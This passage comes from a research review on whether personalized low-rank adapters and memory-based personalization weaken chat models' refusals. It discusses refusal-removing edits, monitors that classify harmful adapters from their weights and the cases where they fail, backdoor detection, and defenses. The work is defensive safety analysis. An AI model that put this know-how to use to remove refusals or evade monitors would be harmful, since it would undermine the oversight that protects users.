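A fair test would compare ranks 1, 8, 64 and full fine-tuning, starting from the same chat model and training the same weight matrices on the same examples in the same order. It would state its scaling rule, tune the learning rate separately for each setting, and use several random seeds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) is a useful precedent because it planned its analysis in advance and held other training conditions constant. It trained small classifiers to flag unsafe prompts, and full fine-tuning beat low-rank adapters by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional learning rates. Training the adapted model to give a one-sentence reason after each verdict closed the gap, so a test of rank should include more than one kind of task.

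Researchers can't match the number of steps, the update size and the amount learned all at once. The amount learned is the most useful to match, because a user wants an adapter that does the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower loss. This is another reason to compare models at equal training loss.

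Researchers could save each model repeatedly during training, record the update size each time, and plot harmful compliance against task accuracy. They would also have to set aside incoherent answers, which the judge model in Paul's experiments also marked as unsafe.

If the curves of harmful compliance against task accuracy coincided for all ranks, rank would matter only through how much the model had learned. If the low-rank curves showed more harmful compliance at the same accuracy, the rank limit would be making refusal loss more likely. Researchers could then keep only the strongest 1, 8 or 64 directions of the full fine-tuning update and test the result. If this reduced update matched an adapter of the same rank on the task but preserved more refusals, the adapter's extra refusal loss would come from how training behaves under the rank limit, since a safer update of that rank was available.

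## What this implies for giving every user a personal adapter

The personal adapters researchers have built so far have enough rank to remove refusals, so the risk depends mostly on what they learn from each user's data. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this risk for a chat model adapted to a real person's history, so a service has to choose its precautions based on indirect evidence.

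### Making an adapter for one person

The most direct method is to train an adapter on each user's data. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this with OPPU, the system they describe in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a task such as tagging movies, using other people's data, then froze that model and trained a small adapter on each person's history. For each task they used the 100 people with the longest histories in LaMP, a public collection of personalization tasks. The average history ranged from 56 items for movie tags to 960 for product ratings.

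Training an adapter for every user is slow, and most phones can't do it. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Profile-to-PEFT, which avoids this training by using a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The base model summarizes the user's history, and a search program adds the most relevant past interactions. An embedding model converts this text into a list of numbers, and the hypernetwork uses them to produce every *A* and *B* matrix in one pass. This is 33 times faster than training an adapter with OPPU.

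In September 2026, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues at Google adapted the idea for phones in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*. Their method runs up to eight examples of the user's writing through the language model already on the phone. For each *A* or *B* matrix, a small network reduces the result to 16 numbers. The matrix is the sum of 16 shared "principal" matrices, each multiplied by one of these numbers. If there were only two principal matrices, *P*₁ and *P*₂, one user's *A* might be 0.9*P*₁ + 0.1*P*₂ and another's 0.2*P*₁ + 1.5*P*₂.

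### Enough rank, but perhaps little training

Profile-to-PEFT uses rank 8. The Google researchers tried ranks 4 and 32 on models with 1 billion and 2.5 billion parameters, which gave adapters of 0.6 to 6.2 million parameters. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) tested an OPPU adapter with 4.19 million parameters. Rank-8 adapters on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers, for example, would have that many (2 × 32 × 65,536).

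Arditi and colleagues removed refusals with a rank-one change to each matrix, so even a rank-4 adapter has more rank than that edit needs. The Google adapters change only attention matrices, so they couldn't reproduce the whole edit. But that restriction offers little protection, because Lee and colleagues eliminated refusals with attention-only adapters trained on harmful examples.

Limited training may protect users more than low rank does. The Google researchers also trained an adapter for each user as a baseline for their hypernetwork, with only two weight updates on eight examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, adapters trained on 100 harmless examples did much less damage than those trained on 5,000. A new user's adapter is probably closer to the 100-example case, but one that a service keeps training for years could end up closer to the 5,000-example case.

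The content of a user's history also matters. In four of OPPU's seven tasks, the answers in a user's training data average only one or two tokens. Qi and colleagues suspect that harmless task data weakens refusals by training a model not to begin its answers in its usual way, and many one-word answers might have this effect. Personal histories can also contain role-play. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that examples which give the model an identity can either strengthen or break its safety training, depending on the examples. Someone who has a chatbot play a criminal in fiction might therefore get a less cautious adapter than someone who asks it for recipes.

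### What developers have measured

Companies already sell fine-tuning to customers who upload their own data. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) notes that the provider doesn't repeat the expensive safety training afterward, and so implicitly assumes that refusals survive. An adapter for every individual is still mostly a research project. The Google researchers say they need to study how to protect the privacy of the people whose data trains the hypernetwork before it is used in production. *On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) argues for millions of personal models built on one shared model, but presents this as an ambition.

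The studies of OPPU, Profile-to-PEFT and the Google system evaluate adapters by accuracy, rating error, fit with the user's preferences, or word overlap with what the user actually wrote. None of these measures would show whether an adapter had made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The OPPU paper lists its model as Llama-2-7B rather than the chat version, so the model may have refused few requests to begin with.

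The nearest direct evidence comes from reward models rather than chat models. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of learning individual preferences and found that personalization could lower reward models' scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. A chat model trained with such a reward model might become worse at judging harm, but the study did not train one. Only one of its three datasets contained real people's preferences, which came from five annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts.

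Another study, *Does Personalization Break Trust?* (2026), personalized intent classifiers, which sort commands such as "set an alarm" into known types and should reject any that fit none of them. Training low-rank adapters on a few examples from a user made rejection worse on all five datasets. A score for detecting unfamiliar commands, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by between 0.09 and 0.46. Part of the decline came from how the researchers measured the model's confidence. Rejecting an unfamiliar command is also a different skill from refusing a harmful one, so this is only weak evidence that personal training can make a model worse at refusing.

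Most experiments on refusals use generic instruction data such as Alpaca, or harmful examples. One person's emails, reviews and questions differ from both because they are repetitive, written in that person's style, and perhaps concentrated on a few subjects. Personal data could therefore be safer to train on than Alpaca, or more dangerous.

A service could respond to this uncertainty by keeping personalization in the prompt, limiting what adapters can change, testing every adapter, or deliberately setting different refusal behavior for authorized users.

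### Keeping personalization in the prompt

If a service puts a user's history or a summary of it in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, the weights stay the same for everyone, so personalization can't rotate the refusal direction or disturb the path from recognizing harm to refusing. The service can also delete a troublesome memory immediately.

The loss in quality may be small. The table shows average results from the Profile-to-PEFT study, which used Qwen2.5-7B. Word overlap measures how much wording the generated text shares with the user's own.

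| Method | Classification accuracy | Word overlap | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 50.5% | 0.287 | 32 ms |
| Summary of the user in the prompt | 56.5% | 0.312 | 67 ms |
| Full history in the prompt | 57.5% | 0.310 | 462 ms |
| OPPU | 56.8% | 0.301 | 36 ms |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 58.0% | 0.322 | 40 ms |

A summary in the prompt gave most of the benefit of a generated adapter and took less than twice as long per answer. Small models on phones may be less able to use such context. On Reddit posts, the one-billion-parameter model in the Google study had a word-overlap score of 26.7 with a shared rank-4 adapter and no personalization, 23.1 with the user's examples in the prompt, and 27.7 with a generated adapter.

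However, personal context can weaken refusals without any change to the weights. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models access to harmless memories from ordinary conversations about hobbies, routines and work. They compared five memory systems, each retrieving three memories per request, with the same prompt without personal information.

| Model | Harmful compliance without memories | With memories, range across five systems |
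|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Average compliance rose for every model and every memory system. In one example, a model with memories of a user's hiking trips treated a dangerous question about fire as a question about campfires. The researchers call this "intent legitimation" because the memories suggest an innocent reason for the request.

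The researchers added conversations on one theme at a time, such as money trouble or illness, to the user's history. With GPT-4o, harmful compliance rose mainly for requests related to the added theme and stayed level or fell for the others. This favors their explanation of the increase over the possibility that having more text to read simply distracted the model, although the added conversations were synthetic.

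They also reduced the problem by having the model check whether personal context was making a harmful request look legitimate, and reflect on that before answering. A service that puts memories in the prompt can add this check because it knows which memories the model saw. An adapter trained on the same history might teach the model to accept harmful requests for the same reasons, but in a form that nobody can read or delete. No one seems to have compared prompts and adapters on the same users.

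### Restricting what an adapter can change

A service that wants the speed of adapters could prevent them from changing the directions that matter for refusals. The best evidence for this option comes from projection methods, several of which kept harmful compliance low even when the training data included harmful examples. Asif and Amiri found that their method, which preserves the subspace of refusal directions during training, protected refusals better than two other activation-based defenses, with consistent results on three sets of harmful requests. This option fits the view that refusal depends on a few directions, but it fits less well with evidence that fine-tuning can work around protected weights or that a stronger compliance signal can override an intact refusal signal.

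*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) mathematically analyzes two other restrictions: keeping the new weights close to the original ones, and adding safety examples to the user's training data. In its theoretical framework, the added examples provably reduce the loss of safety, and the trade-off between safety and capability improves when the safety data and the user's data overlap.

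A provider trains a hypernetwork only once, so one round of safety training could benefit every user. The provider could include harmful requests in that training and penalize the hypernetwork whenever a generated adapter makes the model comply. Profile-to-PEFT and the Google system have no such penalty, so their training does not discourage adapters that weaken refusals. Their objectives reward only a good match to the user's text, except that the Google system also learns to imitate a model that reads the user's examples in its prompt. The Google researchers expect their hypernetwork to work poorly for people unlike anyone in its training data, and the safety training might fail for the same people.

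### Testing and repairing each adapter

The main advantage of testing is that it works whichever explanation of fragility is right. The service can withdraw an adapter that fails, and Mind Lab lists the ability to evaluate, roll back and retire adapters among the advantages of using them instead of changing the shared model. The service can also try to repair the adapter by training it on a few safety examples, which often restores refusals. This works best if fine-tuning has disturbed only the path from recognizing harm to refusing.

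Testing every user's adapter is hard at scale. Running HEx-PHI's 330 requests on a million adapters means generating and judging 330 million answers, and repeating the work whenever the adapters change. Even if an adapter gives no harmful answers to 330 independent requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

A shorter test would wrongly flag many adapters. Suppose the shared model gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests, and the service flags any adapter that gives ten or more harmful answers to 100 requests. If the answers were independent, the test would flag about 2.8% of adapters that had done no damage, or 28,000 in a million. The service could use the short test to decide which adapters need a longer one.

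The test should also include jailbreaks. The medical version of Llama 2 that Chhabra and colleagues studied passed a plain test but often failed against optimized jailbreak strings. An adapter close to the point where refusals fail could pass a plain test and fail after the next update.

Adapters are harder to test and repair on a phone. A phone can generate answers to test requests, but the Google researchers consider training on one computationally prohibitive, so it couldn't easily repair a bad adapter by training it on safety examples. It could instead discard the adapter or shrink it. Shrinking restored many refusals in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but it would presumably also weaken the personalization.

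Safety is harder to check if the service combines a personal adapter with others, such as one for writing code. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) recommends first checking that each adapter belongs to the right model and has a measurable effect. These checks found a public adapter for Llama-3.1-8B that barely changed the weights, and showed that two of four adapters considered for a Mistral model were made for a different version. The paper also notes that tests of single adapters don't show how a combination will behave. Its tests covered ordinary tasks, but the same must hold for refusals, since two adapters could each use up part of the model's margin of safety. *Compress then Merge* (2026) warns that merging adapters makes it harder to trace bad behavior to its source.

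### Whether an adapter's weights reveal a loss of refusals

Reading the weights would take much less compute than generating millions of answers. Paul tested this idea on 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, including the adapters trained on reversed human preferences. For each adapter, he used singular value decomposition to describe the size, shape and direction of the weight change in every layer, then trained a simple classifier on those descriptions.

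He reports accuracy as AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen bad adapter above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 1.00 when separating healthy adapters from altered ones, with no mistakes on the 11 adapters held back for testing. It also perfectly separated adapters trained on reversed preferences about harmlessness from those trained on reversed preferences about helpfulness.

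These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. All ten healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, while the reversed ones came from direct preference optimization, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the training method rather than the harm. The comparison between the two kinds of reversed preferences avoids this problem because the training settings were identical. But it had only five test adapters, and these closely resembled the ones the classifier was trained on, because adapters of each kind shared a random seed and differed mainly in how long they were trained.

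The classifier failed on adapters made by another method, which writes a change in activations directly into the weights. It rated every one of them healthier than every adapter made by preference optimization, an AUC of 0.00. The adapters from this other method had also broken the model's ability to write, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would rate a working adapter made in an unfamiliar way. Still, a monitor that might rate the worst adapters as the healthiest isn't safe to use alone.

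Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72. Most of that correlation came from the gap between the healthy adapters and the rest. The classifier scored the adapters trained on reversed helpfulness preferences as almost certainly altered, yet their average harmful compliance was only about four percentage points above that of the healthy ones. A service that used the score to detect lost refusal behavior would have rejected these adapters for little reason.

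*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy on the related problem of finding adapters with a planted backdoor, in three families of small models. The two studies show that weights can carry clear traces of deliberate tampering. Neither study tested a personal adapter that weakens refusals by accident. Such an adapter has no planted trace to find, and Paul acknowledges that accidental changes are likely to be harder to detect.

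### Whether one check could cover every user

If every personal adapter is a mixture of the same parts, a provider might be able to check the parts once instead of testing each adapter. This is an inference from how the systems work, and no one appears to have tested whether it holds for refusals.

Sui and colleagues trained separate OPPU adapters for many users and found a somewhat encouraging overlap in the output directions the adapters changed. Only 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of other users' adapters, compared with 0.78% for random directions. Removing the directions that came from the task itself barely changed this result. But between a third and nearly half of each update lay outside the shared directions, and that part could be what affects refusals.

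LINEUP relies entirely on shared parts. It mixes whole low-rank updates from a common bank, then adjusts the activations with a correction controlled by eight numbers for each user. The proportions in the mixture can't be negative and always add up to one, which makes mixtures easier to check. If the updates' effects simply add, no mixture can weaken refusal more than its most harmful update does alone. For example, suppose a model refuses a request as long as its refusal margin is above zero, and the margin starts at 3. If one shared update lowers it by 2 and another by 1, a mixture of 60% of the first and 40% of the second lowers it by 1.6, so the model still refuses.

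Real networks aren't linear, so this holds at best for small updates. One part might weaken the signal of harm in an early layer while another makes a later layer less responsive to it, and only the two together would stop a refusal. LINEUP also chooses a new mixture for each request, so a user has no single adapter to test. A provider would have to search the bank for dangerous mixtures and search the eight numbers for dangerous settings. That search is large, but far smaller than one over 4.19 million numbers.

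The Google system is harder to check because it mixes the *A* and *B* matrices separately. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) sets out the algebra for merging two adapters this way. With two principal matrices on each side:

```
(b₁B₁ + b₂B₂)(a₁A₁ + a₂A₂)
    = a₁b₁ B₁A₁ + a₂b₂ B₂A₂ + a₂b₁ B₁A₂ + a₁b₂ B₂A₁
```

The last two terms combine a half from one pair with a half from the other, so testing *B*₁*A*₁ and *B*₂*A*₂ separately would not cover them. With 16 matrices on each side there are 256 products, and only 16 are matching pairs. The published design also doesn't require the amounts to add up to one, so an unusual user could receive a part at several times the strength the provider tested.

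One kind of check does carry over to every mixture. If none of the shared *B* matrices can write along a direction *r*, then no combination of them can either:

```
rᵀB₁ = 0 and rᵀB₂ = 0,  so  rᵀ(b₁B₁ + b₂B₂) = 0
```

A provider could confirm once, from the weights, that no current or future user's adapter can write directly along the refusal direction. An adapter could still stop the model from refusing by changing what later layers compute or by strengthening the signal to comply.

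### Letting refusals differ between users

Under most proposals for personalization, refusals should stay the same for everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for "bounded personalization", in which models learn individual values within universal safety limits. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which personalizes reward models, suggests adding a shared safety model to filter unsafe answers. Such a filter would still work after an adapter had removed the main model's refusals, as long as the service didn't personalize the filter too.

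Some users have good reasons to want different refusals. For example, a vaccine researcher may need virus information that a model should not give to everyone. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song et al., 2026) proposes adapters that relax refusals on one subject for people whose credentials the provider has checked. The provider keeps the adapters on its own servers, and users receive only the answers. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused expert-level questions on three sensitive subjects and requests involving more general harms.

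| Authorized subject | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

Refusals fell mainly where the researchers intended, and general ability hardly changed. The model answered 54% of questions correctly on authorized subjects and 7% on the others. But authorizing chemistry also lowered refusals on biology by 18 percentage points, and authorizing cybersecurity lowered refusals of general harms by 14. This leakage makes sense if different kinds of refusal use separate but overlapping directions. The leakage grew when the researchers left a closely related subject out of the examples the model was supposed to keep refusing.

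Palette is the most deliberate of these options, since the provider decides which refusals to relax and can measure the result for each subject instead of each user. It depends on the provider keeping control of the adapter. OPPU presents private ownership of the model as an advantage, but a user who holds both the model and the adapter can change either one, whatever their credentials. Palette assumes that someone has already verified each user's authorization, and describes that verification as an open problem.

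*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a hypernetwork to generate an adapter from a chosen set of safety policies, such as those on privacy or misinformation. Ten policies allow 1,024 possible sets, too many to train a model for each. With every policy on, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's share of safe answers rose from 80.0% to 97.6%, slightly above the 97.0% from ordinary safety training on the same policies. So a generated adapter can add safety behavior as well as put it at risk, which fits the evidence that low-rank updates can teach refusals.

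Switching a policy off had a weaker effect. A version trained without the final preference stage still gave safe answers to 90.9% of harmful requests when the relevant policy was off. For some subjects, such as violence, safety barely fell, because the switch controls only what the adapter adds and the original model had already learned to refuse.
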